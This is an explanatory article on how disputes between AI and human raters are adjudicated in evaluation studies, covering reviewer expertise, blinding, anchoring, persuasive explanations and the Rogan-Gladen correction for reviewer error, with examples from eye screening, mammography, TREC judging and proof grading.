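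A classification dispute is about what a visible abnormality is, for example whether a cloudy area is an infection or fluid. Discussion resolved most of these disputes within a panel but did not improve agreement between panels on airspace opacity. Infection and fluid can look identical on a chest radiograph, so the radiologists may have been debating something they couldn't determine from the image. Duggan and colleagues suggest that such cases may need another kind of imaging. They had no CT scans to check against, so they could show which procedures produce repeatable labels but not which labels were right.

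### Specialists as reviewers

In the retinal and chest studies, the people who disagreed also settled the disagreements. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) used reviewers with more training. It tested the algorithm from the earlier retinal study against 13 regional graders from Thailand's national screening program, using 25,326 of the program's photographs. The graders were general ophthalmologists, nurses or technicians, and the reviewers were retinal specialists from Thailand, India and the United States.

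Two specialists graded each disputed image independently, then took turns revising their grades, each seeing the other's grade and comments. If they still disagreed after three grades each, a senior specialist decided. The reviewers therefore had more expertise, more time and a form of discussion, but they saw the same photographs as everyone else.

The specialists reviewed every image on which the algorithm and the regional grader disagreed, if either had graded it moderate or worse. Where the two agreed and no specialist reviewed the image, their shared grade counted as correct. By this standard, the algorithm detected 96.8% of moderate or worse cases and the regional graders 73.4%. Specificity was 95.6% for the algorithm and 98.0% for the graders.

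The specialists also reviewed a random 5% of the agreed images, and Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used the results to estimate what a full review would have found. Sensitivity fell to 86.2% for the algorithm and 61.1% for the graders, and specificity fell by about 2 points for both. The adjusted and unadjusted figures together imply that there were about 500 images that both raters wrongly graded as moderate or worse, and about 300 diseased ones that both missed. These numbers are rough, because the specialists checked only 1,250 agreed images, and both raters had graded just 75 of those as moderate or worse. The abstract gives the higher, unadjusted sensitivities.

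The algorithm's large lead in sensitivity remained after the correction, but its lead in overall accuracy was less than 1 percentage point, because only about 12% of the images showed moderate or worse disease and the algorithm raised more false alarms on the rest. Most of the disputed images were fairly ambiguous, and the specialists reviewing them tended to err towards calling disease because the purpose was screening. This may have helped the algorithm, since it favors a rater that raises false alarms over one that misses cases.

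A retinal specialist can usually correct the reading of a nurse or technician who can't yet recognize a subtle lesion. But when retinal specialists in general make a mistake, a second specialist will probably make it too. To detect that kind of mistake, researchers need evidence from outside the disputed reading, such as the later cancer diagnoses that breast-screening studies use.

### Evidence that the first rater lacked

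Spending more time on a photograph won't help a reviewer see what it doesn't show. Diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina, is hard to see in an ordinary color photograph. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) shows it much better because it produces a cross-section of the retina. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026), an ophthalmologist with over fifteen years of experience provided the reference grades from photographs alone. The study left macular edema out of the grading because it couldn't be detected reliably from the photographs. If it had been included, a model and an ophthalmologist could both have missed the swelling and graded an eye as healthy, and a more senior ophthalmologist could have confirmed that grade from the same photograph.

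If a reviewer consults an earlier scan and overrules a rater who saw only the current one, the rating was wrong, but the rater may have read the current scan correctly. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* (2026) has a design that can distinguish misreadings from missing information. It compared an AI system with clinicians' decisions about whether patients with neovascular macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the central retina, needed an injection. Three senior specialists, who didn't know what the system or the clinician had decided, reviewed every disagreement at three levels of information: the current scan alone, the current and earlier scans, and the full clinical record. The rater probably misread the scan if the specialists reject the rating after seeing only that scan, but more likely lacked a relevant fact if they reject it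 only after reading the record.

The same care is needed when the model is missing information. *Diagnostic Agreement Between a General-Purpose AI Model and Retinal Specialists* (2026) compared a model given only retinal photographs with a specialist reference that also used clinical context. The model showed limited agreement with the reference, but a person given only the photographs would also have lacked that context.

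Most reviewers in eye research don't get new evidence. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil et al., 2025) examined the published evidence for 36 approved AI products that analyze images of the eye. Diagnostic accuracy was measured on 167 datasets, and the people who set the reference standard typically graded the same images that the AI received. One person labelled the images in 29 datasets, two in 43, and three or more in 41. The number of graders was not specified for the other 54. Many studies called their graders "experts" without reporting their years of experience or familiarity with the task. Some studies with a single grader adjudicated only the cases where the AI and the grader disagreed, which leaves their shared errors in place.

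Other recent studies use a senior reviewer to settle disputes between humans instead. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), which tested a retinal camera in Liberia, two optometrists graded each patient's images and a senior retina ophthalmologist decided where they disagreed. None of them saw the AI's results. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) also had two graders and a senior expert with 25 years of grading experience. In the Liberian design, the AI's answers don't affect which images the senior doctor reviews, so the reference standard doesn't favour the AI. But if both optometrists miss the same lesion, the senior doctor never sees it.

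### A reviewer with less information

A reviewer can be more experienced than the first raters and still know less about the case. *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* (Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 105 patients with advanced gum disease. Two specialists, with 7 and 8 years of experience, classified every patient from the complete dental chart and X-ray. They disagreed on 12 patients and settled 5 by discussion. A third specialist, with 12 years of experience, decided the other 7.

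This third specialist's institution had no permission to see the records, so the specialist received only the written summaries that the researchers had prepared for the models. All three models matched the third specialist's classification in all seven cases. This agreement is weaker evidence for the models than it sounds, because the specialist and the models had the same information. If a summary left out the detail that the first two specialists disagreed about, neither the third specialist nor the models could have known.

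In seven cases, the reviewer was working from the models' own summaries. Kızıltoprak and colleagues found that excluding these cases had little effect on the overall results. For the stage of disease, ChatGPT's kappa went from 0.98 to 0.97, Claude's from 0.73 to 0.69 and Gemini's from 0.92 to 0.90. ChatGPT agreed less closely with each of the two original specialists (kappas of 0.87 and 0.89) than with the adjudicated stage. One would expect this if adjudication had removed some of the specialists' individual mistakes, but part of the difference may come from the seven cases.

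### A third opinion from an equal

Sometimes the reviewer is just another person with no clear advantage in expertise or information. Suppose that three raters each label 80% of two-label items correctly and make their mistakes independently. If a model and a human disagree and the third rater agrees with the model, the model has an 80% chance of being right. If the third rater were instead a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, that chance would be 95%.

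Even 80% is optimistic. Disputed items are usually harder than average, so a rater who is right on 80% of all items may be right on far fewer of these. The raters' mistakes may also be correlated. If the third rater always made the same mistakes as the model, the extra vote would leave the chance that the model is right at 50%.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, obtained a third opinion of this kind. In that track, AI systems answered questions and cited passages as evidence. Trained human judges and GPT-4o each rated whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in the answer. An independent human judge then carefully re-rated 537 randomly chosen sentence-passage pairs on which GPT-4o and the first human judge had disagreed.

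When the first human judge had not seen GPT-4o's label, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the disputed pairs, agreed with the first judge on 31%, and chose a third label on the other 18%. When the first human judge had seen GPT-4o's label before giving their own, the independent judge agreed with GPT-4o on 52% of the disputed pairs and with the first judge on 37%.

A reviewer who didn't read anything could have produced a similar result by answering "partial support" to every disputed pair, because GPT-4o chose that label more often than the first judges did. In the full set of ratings that humans made without seeing GPT-4o's label, this reviewer would have matched GPT-4o on about 55% of disputed pairs and the human on about 29%. The independent judge didn't do this, since half of that judge's labels were "full support". Kappa is more informative here because a constant answer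 scores 0. It was 0.29 between the independent judge and GPT-4o, and −0.03 between the independent judge and the first human. So the independent judge tended to side with GPT-4o, but the agreement was modest.

Careful rereading exposed mistakes by both human judges and GPT-4o. Thakur and colleagues describe human judges who chose "no support" because they had overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others chose "full support" for sentences that the passage didn't back up, perhaps because they were relying on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o made mistakes such as confusing police with security specialists and ignoring the end of a sentence.

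These results are good evidence that another competent person would often reject the first human's labels, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4o is the better judge, because the independent judge could simply have an idea of what counts as support that is similar to GPT-4o's. The paper's abstract suggests that AI judges "can be a reliable alternative" for this task. Its conclusion and that of *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a longer account of the same work, are more tentative. Both present the result as evidence of "widely divergent opinions" and only "perhaps" as support for using AI judges. Choosing between these readings would require a reviewer with a real advantage, or several independent judges whose agreement with one another could be compared with their agreement with GPT-4o.

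### A stronger model as the reviewer

Researchers can also send disputes to a more capable model. Fatigue doesn't affect it on long passages, and its training data may include relevant facts that the first human rater didn't know. But it was probably trained on much of the same text as the model under review, so the two may make the same mistakes, such as repeating a false belief that is common in a profession's textbooks.

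In the TREC study, a second model, Llama-3.1 405B, re-rated the disputed pairs along with the independent human. Where the first judges hadn't seen GPT-4o's labels, Llama's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, twice the independent human's, and its kappa with the first judges was −0.20. Both models labelled about half the pairs "partial support". Their agreement alone doesn't show whether they were right about those pairs or share a tendency to choose the middle option.

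Shared errors can inflate a model's lead considerably. In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot replies, the model was right in 120 of the 200 disputes and the human in 80. Suppose the reviewing model repeats half of the first model's 80 mistakes and judges every other dispute correctly. It then decides 160 disputes in the first model's favor and 40 in the human's, so a true lead of 4 percentage points appears to be 12.

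Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. Kızıltoprak and colleagues ran every gum-disease case three times, and Claude gave the same wrong stage all three times for 7 patients. A different company's model may or may not help. Claude and Gemini both understaged patients whose gum measurements indicated Stage III disease but whose bone loss looked milder, but ChatGPT did not.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used a stronger model to review disagreements between AI and human graders in a set of 1,000 attempted proofs of olympiad problems. Human experts had graded each proof from 0 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as a pass. Three inexpensive models graded the same proofs, and their joint verdict was a pass only if all three passed the proof. This verdict differed from the human one on 121 proofs. The models passed 45 that the experts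 had failed and failed 76 that the experts had passed. The stronger model, GPT-5.5, then graded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades.

| Dispute | Proofs reviewed | GPT-5.5 sided with the models | GPT-5.5 sided with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models passed, human failed | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Models failed, human passed | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| All | 40 | 18 | 22 |

Grayzel writes that GPT-5.5 backed the human slightly more often in both groups, but in the second group it backed the models more often, by 8 to 7. The overall split of 22 to 18 in the human's favor could easily be chance if the two sides were equally accurate (p = 0.64). The sample also includes more than half of the disputes in the first group but only a fifth of those in the second. If each group's proportions held across all 121 disputes, the models would win about 59 and the human 62.

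GPT-5.5 failed 15 of the 25 proofs that the human had failed (60%) and 8 of the 15 that the human had passed (53%), so its verdict had little to do with which side had passed the proof. The models and the human may be about equally reliable on these proofs, or GPT-5.5 may be no better than either of them at judging the hard ones. Errors that GPT-5.5 shares with the cheaper models could explain some of the 18 cases in which it sided with them, but not the 22 in which it sided with the human, so those 22 verdicts are more persuasive.

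GPT-5.5 was also limited by its instructions, which were the same as those given to the models it was reviewing and allowed only scores of 0, 1, 6 or 7. Of the 45 proofs that the models passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. The closest scores available to a model were 1 and 6, and a 6 is a pass. Greater mathematical ability doesn't help a reviewer if the instructions don't allow the right score. When GPT-5.5 sided with the human in this group, it gave the proof a 0 or a 1, so the two agreed that the proof should fail but often disagreed about how good it was.

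GPT-5.5's explanations often depended on a single technical point, such as whether an olympiad contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A stronger model can check whether the theorem applies, but the competition's marking conventions determine whether the contestant may leave out the proof.

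## What the reviewer is shown

Even a reviewer with the right skills can be swayed by the information shown with an item. Suppose a reviewer has to judge the 200 chatbot replies that a model and a human labelled differently. The researchers could show only those replies and their source passages, or mix in control items. They could also show the two conflicting labels, with or without who gave each one and why.

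| What the reviewer sees | Bias it lets in | Useful evidence it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed items alone | The reviewer knows that each item is disputed, and may guess which side gave which rating | Both ratings and the reasons for them |
| Disputed items mixed with controls | Little beyond the reviewer's own leanings | Both ratings and the reasons for them |
| Both ratings, without their sources | Either rating can pull the reviewer towards it, and the reviewer may not consider a third answer | How reliable each rater is, and the reasons |
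| Both ratings, with sources and reasons | Trust or distrust of AI, and the appeal of the better-written argument | Nothing that the raters had to offer |

One disadvantage of withholding the reasons is that a reviewer may overlook a statement near the end of a passage, as some of the TREC judges did. A note pointing to the statement would probably prevent that.

### A blinded review in eye screening

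Goatman, Charnley and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, tested software that removes normal retinal photographs so that people don't have to grade them. They ran it in four configurations on 8,271 screening visits in South London and compared the results with the grades screening staff had already given. In 32 eyes, the staff had found disease serious enough to send the patient to a specialist ("referable" disease), but at least one configuration had found nothing wrong.

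In all 32 disputes, the human had called the eye diseased and the software had not, so a reviewer who knew that an eye was disputed could have worked out what each had decided. To prevent this, Goatman and colleagues added 48 control eyes on which the human and the software had agreed. The reviewers saw all 80 eyes in random order, with every available photograph of each eye but no earlier results.

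Twenty-five graders from 16 English screening programmes took part, typically spending about two minutes on each eye. Only the verdicts of the 11 senior graders, who settle disputes in their own programmes, counted. An eye was judged referable if at least 8 of the 11 found referable features, and not referable if 3 or fewer did. If 4 to 7 did, the dispute was left unsettled. The rule is demanding, since deciding each verdict by coin toss would have left about 77% of the eyes unsettled. The senior graders' verdicts settled 28 of the 32.

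| Outcome of the review | Disputed eyes |
|---|---|
| Referable disease of the macula (the center of the retina) | 14 |
| Photographs too poor to assess | 2 |
| Not referable | 9 |
| Signs of macular disease, but not referable under the English rules | 3 |
| No consensus | 4 |

Goatman and colleagues count the first two rows as 16 misses by the software. The two unassessable eyes are closer to "neither", since the human had called them referable. The software was still wrong to pass them. In the other 12 settled disputes, the software was right that the eye was not referable. The human grader had diagnosed one of these eyes with proliferative retinopathy, the most severe grade.

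The count also depended on a decision the researchers made after the review. The senior graders had found macular disease in 17 eyes, but three of them had only red lesions and belonged to patients with normal vision. Under the English rules that is background retinopathy, so the researchers counted those three eyes in the software's favor.

The 11 senior graders were unanimous on only 6 of the software's 16 misses, and all 25 graders agreed on only 3. Goatman and colleagues point out that at least one senior grader would also have missed each of the other 10 cases. But even skilled graders seldom all agree. If each of the 11 independently had a 90% chance of recognizing the disease, all of them would recognize it in only 31% of diseased eyes. The lack of unanimity is therefore a better argument against relying on a single reviewer than against the panel's verdicts.

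The same study also had a second review, apparently without controls. Two senior graders from the local programme re-examined the disputes over whether an eye had any disease, again without seeing the earlier results. They changed 326 visits from "no disease" to "disease" and 48 the other way. Goatman and colleagues suggest that these reviewers were more sensitive to disease than the routine staff. However, one configuration of the software alone flagged 3,094 visits whose final grade was "no disease", so the reviewers overturned fewer than one in ten of the disputed "no disease" grades. Mixing in undisputed normal eyes as controls would have shown how often the reviewers found disease in those too.

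### Reviewers who can see the ratings

McCray, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of DentalMonitoring’s artificial intelligence*, gave their reviewer much more information. DentalMonitoring's software looks for detached brackets, open clips and missing ties in photographs that patients with braces take at home. A panel of three orthodontists assessed the same photographs. Where the software and the panel disagreed, an outside expert received the full set of photographs, definitions with examples, and both answers. The expert's decision became the reference standard.

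It is hard to say which side this favored, because the expert may have deferred to three colleagues or may have suspected that they had overlooked something. McCray and colleagues describe the review as a way to reduce the effects of human fatigue and perceptual bias, which suggests that they were thinking more about the panel's mistakes than the software's. They had compiled the data for a regulatory submission, and the company employs one of them.

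McCray and colleagues' final tables show 81 errors by the software in 1,959 assessments. Only disputed cases went to the expert, so these 81 must be disputes that the expert decided against the software. They don't report how many the expert decided in its favor, so readers can't tell how much the review raised the software's scores, or whether the expert usually sided with it.

Hiding which answer came from the software would have helped only partly. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whichever source they thought it came from. A reviewer who sees two anonymous ratings can't favor one because it is labelled human or AI, but a wrong rating can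 still influence the verdict.

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 scored simulated air traffic control messages from 1 to 5, and one human expert re-scored 180 of them in a file that showed GPT-5.5's scores next to the blank fields. The two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.60, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, probably inflated the agreement.

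The remaining disagreement is more informative. On average, the expert scored the messages 0.79 points higher than GPT-5.5. Anchoring would have pulled the expert's scores towards GPT-5.5's, so the gap would probably have been larger in a blinded review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice they received. If this expert did the same, the gap without anchoring would have been about 1.1 points.

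### Knowing that the first reader was an AI

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists behave differently when they know whether an AI or another radiologist read a mammogram first. The study used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. An AI system or one of five radiologists drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then reviewed the mammograms as second readers and could accept, dismiss or add boxes. The researchers chose at random whether to give a second reader the AI's boxes or a radiologist's, and whether to reveal which it was. Biopsies and two years of follow-up established who had cancer, so the reference standard didn't depend on the readers.

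Second readers corrected the first reader's errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether that reader was a human or an AI, and in 13.6% when they did not (p = 0.029). This comparison, from the results section, includes both human and AI first readers, although the paper's abstract attributes the difference to knowing that the first reader was an AI. Disclosure seems to have made the second readers more careful, but the published models don't test whether it mattered more when the first reader was an AI, so the study doesn't establish that they were reacting to AI in particular.

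After Sossavi and colleagues also adjusted for whether the first reader had been right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. They interpret this as greater scrutiny of the AI, but its mistakes may have been easier to recognize. Second readers rejected 63% of its boxes around large benign calcium deposits but 21% of those around benign masses. The AI also raised more false alarms than the radiologists, so the final decisions were less accurate overall when it read first (80.8% against 85.0%).

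Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a radiologist had marked. They knew the first reader's identity in seven of these cases and not in the other six, so the "AI" label is unlikely to be the main explanation. Most of the 13 were small masses or subtle asymmetries, which are easy to doubt. Reviewers in an NHS breast-screening study also overruled correct AI calls. If a reviewer is more likely to reject one side's correct ratings than the other's, the count of disputes each side wins will be wrong even if the reviewer is usually right.

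### Explanations as evidence and persuasion

A model's explanation may point the reviewer to evidence that takes a few seconds to check, such as "The last sentence of the passage names the winner." An explanation can also persuade by being confident and well written. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that points to a particular sentence is therefore safer than one that praises an answer's depth and clarity.

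Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Participants who disagreed with GPT-4 saw the message: "Here is a judgment that disagrees with your choice. Is it reasonable?" They then saw GPT-4's explanation, which was not labeled as GPT-4's. They could call the judgment wrong, or call it reasonable and either keep or change their choice.

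The human raters called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. In another 41%, they found the judgment reasonable but still preferred their own.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's judgments may help people make better judgments. That is possible, but they don't report whether participants' revised choices were better. Participants read an argument against their choice but none for it, and only when they disagreed with GPT-4, so any change could only increase agreement with it.

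The same paper contains explanations that are plausible but wrong. In one example, GPT-4 has to check the total price of some books. It correctly lists subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, then adds them up to $295, the wrong total that one of the chatbots had given. When given only the question, GPT-4 gets the right answer, $280. On ten math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments with the standard prompt.

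GPT-4 could justify opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers. Given two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it preferred whichever came first and described that answer as more detailed. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of pairs of similar answers, GPT-4 kept the same verdict only 65% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues could easily have produced explanations for a control arm by swapping the answers. On questions with known answers, they could have shown some participants an explanation for the right answer and others an equally fluent explanation for the wrong one. Suppose that 40% of participants change their choice when the explanation is right and 5% do when it is wrong. If right and wrong explanations are equally common, 89% of the changes will be improvements. If 35% change when the explanation is wrong instead of 5%, only 53% will be. We can't tell from the 34%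 that Zheng and colleagues found which situation their participants were in. Some participants might also have changed their choice just because they heard that another judge disagreed, and testing that would need a separate control arm.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

Other researchers have given experts wrong advice and measured how many followed it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

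| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these figures compare right advice with wrong advice and have no baseline without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation that did include one, in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with no AI advice. According to the same article, explaining the AI's decision doesn't reliably solve the problem and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

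Rosbach and colleagues studied a real AI system with realistic errors. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 pairs of estimates, the expert moved to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Taking every change as a sign that the AI was right would therefore have been a mistake more than half the time. On average, though, the AI brought the experts' percentages closer to the truth. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next.

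Experts aren't always this easily led. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no such bias in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Much of the stronger evidence for the bias came from online workers who had no stake in the task and had an incentive to finish quickly.

People can also give advice too little weight. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification, saw AI advice and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Showing reviewers the model's rating could therefore bias them toward or against the model, and researchers can't correct for that bias without measuring it in their own reviewers.

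### A blinded verdict first, then the arguments

A two-stage review lets the reviewer use the arguments without losing the blinded verdict. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, used a simple version with 50 physicians, who answered questions about a patient with chest pain and then reconsidered after receiving GPT-4's advice. Asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarizes. A version for settling disputes could work as follows:

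1. The reviewer judges disputed and control items in random order without seeing any ratings. The form allows "neither" and "can't tell", asks for a reason, and saves the verdict so that nobody can alter it later.
2. The reviewer reads an argument for each rating. The researchers hide the sources, randomize the order and keep the arguments to a similar length. Each argument has to identify the part of the item or the rule that it relies on.
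3. The reviewer gives a second verdict and explains any change.
4. The researchers publish both verdicts for every item.

Changing a verdict should take no more work than keeping it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Human raters often give a label without reasons, so someone may have to write the argument for their side. The original rater is the best person to ask. If that isn't possible, one writer could prepare both arguments, which would at least make them similar in style.

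Suppose the reviewer applies this procedure to the 200 disputes among 1,000 chatbot replies. After reading the arguments, the reviewer switches from siding with the human to siding with the model in 25 disputes, and from the model to the human in 5.

| | Blinded verdict | After the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes won by the model | 110 | 130 |
| Disputes won by the human | 90 | 70 |
| Model's lead in accuracy | 2 points | 6 points |

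The arguments tripled the model's lead, either by correcting the reviewer's slips or by misleading the reviewer. Control items, whose correct labels are known, can help distinguish the two. Suppose the reviewer judges 100 control items correctly in the first stage, then switches to the wrong label on 10 after reading arguments for both the right and wrong labels. At that rate, misleading arguments could explain about 9 of the 25 changes in the model's favor and all 5 in the human's. Without those changes, the model would win 126 disputes to 74, a lead of 5.2 points. The correction is rough because disputed items are usually harder than controls, and reviewers may be easier to mislead on them.

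Reviewers may also change some verdicts because they are looking at the item a second time. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing a model's output, on the same day and without a comparison group. That design can't separate the effect of the output from the effect of a second attempt. In a two-stage review, researchers could have the reviewer reconsider a random share of the items without seeing any arguments, and compare how often the verdict changes with and without them.

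When the two verdicts differ, the researchers can give the item to a new reviewer with the cited sentence or image region highlighted but without the argument. If the new reviewer reaches the changed verdict, the evidence was probably enough to justify it. If not, the first reviewer may have been responding to how the argument was written, and the blinded verdict is safer to count.

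## Correcting for the reviewer's own errors

A blinded reviewer can still make mistakes. If researchers know how often the reviewer wrongly rejects each side's rating, they can use the verdicts to estimate the share of disputes in which the model was right.

### From the verdicts to the truth

Call that share *q*. Let *a* be the chance that the reviewer sides with the model when the model is right, and *b* the chance that the reviewer sides with the human when the human is right. With only two labels, the reviewer sides with the model correctly in a share *qa* of the disputes and wrongly in a share (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*). Together these make up *p*, the share of verdicts that the model wins:

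p = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

The right-hand side equals (a + b − 1)q + (1 − b), so solving for *q* gives:

q = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For example, the earlier reviewing model that shared half of the first model's mistakes had an *a* of 1 and a *b* of 0.5. It sided with the first model in 80% of the disputes, and the formula recovers the true share of 60%.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They use it to estimate how many people have a disease from a test that makes mistakes. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 225 pregnant people in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study, the test had been positive for 94.1% of infected people and negative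 for 96.9% of uninfected people. At those rates, about 7 of the 225 would test positive without having HIV, and the corrected estimate of HIV prevalence is 2.4%.

The formula divides by zero when *a* + *b* equals 1. This happens if the reviewer tosses a coin, which makes *a* and *b* both 0.5, or always sides with the human, which makes *a* 0 and *b* 1. In both cases the reviewer is as likely to side with the model when it is wrong as when it is right, so the verdicts carry no information about *q*. When *a* + *b* is close to 1, the formula gives an estimate, but it is very unstable. If *a* + *b* is 1.05, a change of 1 percentage point in *p* moves the estimate of *q* by 20 points.

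### Two reviews that pick the wrong winner

Take the 200 disputes among 1,000 chatbot replies again, with two different reviewers.

| | Reviewer who shares the humans' habits | Reviewer who defers to the model |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| *b* | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Disputes in which the model is right | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| Verdicts the model wins correctly | 72 | 76 |
| Verdicts the model wins wrongly | 8 | 48 |
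| All verdicts the model wins | 80 (40%) | 124 (62%) |
| Model's apparent lead in accuracy | −4 points | +4.8 points |
| Model's true lead in accuracy | +4 points | −4 points |

Each reviewer is right in almost three quarters of the disputes (72% and 74%), but both name the wrong winner.

The first reviewer could be a specialist who learned from the same textbooks as the human raters. Where those textbooks are right, the specialist agrees with the humans, so *b* is high. Where the textbooks are wrong, the specialist tends to repeat the humans' mistake and reject the model's correct rating, so *a* is low. Reviewers who follow the same unwritten labelling conventions as the human raters would produce the same pattern.

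The second reviewer finds the model persuasive. Deferring to the model raises *a*, because the verdict is right whenever the model is, but it lowers *b*. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report from the radiology site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. If a human had found those cancers and the AI had missed them, *b* would be the reviewer's chance of finding them too. The radiologists weren't deciding between an AI and a colleague, though, and a colleague's mark on the image would probably have limited the drop.

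People may not notice that a model is misleading them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions, discuss some of them with a language model and then answer again. When nobody told them the correct answers, a model that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that always argued for the right answer. With feedback after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. The conversations lasted up to five minutes, and at least some participants were undergraduates, so expert reviewers may do better. Still, the result supports giving reviewers practice items with feedback before they begin.

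The formula also gives a simple test of whether the side with more verdicts was right more often. The model's margin is its share of the verdicts minus the human's. As long as *a* + *b* is more than 1, the model was right more often than the human if its margin is greater than *a* − *b*. With the first reviewer, the model's margin is −20 points and *a* − *b* is −30, so the model was right more often. With the second, the margin is 24 points and *a* − *b* is 35, so the human was right more often. If a reviewer recognizes both sides' correct ratings equally well, *a* − *b* is zero, and the reviewer's mistakes shrink the winner's margin but don't reverse it, except by chance.

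A verdict that goes against the reviewer's leaning deserves more trust than one that goes with it. The first reviewer leans toward the human, and is right 90% of the time when siding with the model (72 of 80) but only 60% of the time when siding with the human (72 of 120). The second reviewer leans toward the model, and is right 95% of the time when siding with the human but only 61% of the time when siding with the model.

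### Measuring the reviewer

The most direct way to measure *a* and *b* is to mix in control items with known answers, each with one right and one wrong rating. Controls where the model was right measure *a*, and controls where the human was right measure *b*.

The controls have to be about as hard as the disputes. Suppose the first reviewer, whose *a* and *b* are 0.6 and 0.9 on the disputes, scores 0.95 and 0.98 on easier controls. Because those scores are almost perfect, the formula only raises the share of disputes the model wins from 40% to 41%, when the true share is 60%. Items on which everyone already agreed, like the controls in the South London eye study, tend to be easy, so they would poorly measure the reviewer's skill on disputes.

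*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers of computer code with much harder controls. These included 60 faulty patches, or proposed changes to a program, that pass a popular benchmark's tests but fail a stricter set. Another 30 patches pass both sets and were first labelled correct. A recheck found that three of those 30 were wrong, because each mishandles an input that neither set covers. A reviewer who had spotted one of these faults would have lost marks for it. Such mistakes in the answer key make a good reviewer look worse. But a key written by colleagues who share the reviewer's misconceptions makes the reviewer look better, because it counts their shared mistakes as correct.

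Researchers can also have the same reviewer judge some disputes twice, without mentioning that they are repeats. If there are only two possible labels, one verdict must be wrong whenever the two differ. So if the reviewer's verdicts differ on 20% of the repeated disputes, at least 10% of the verdicts from the two rounds are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, since a reviewer who makes the same mistake both times looks consistent.

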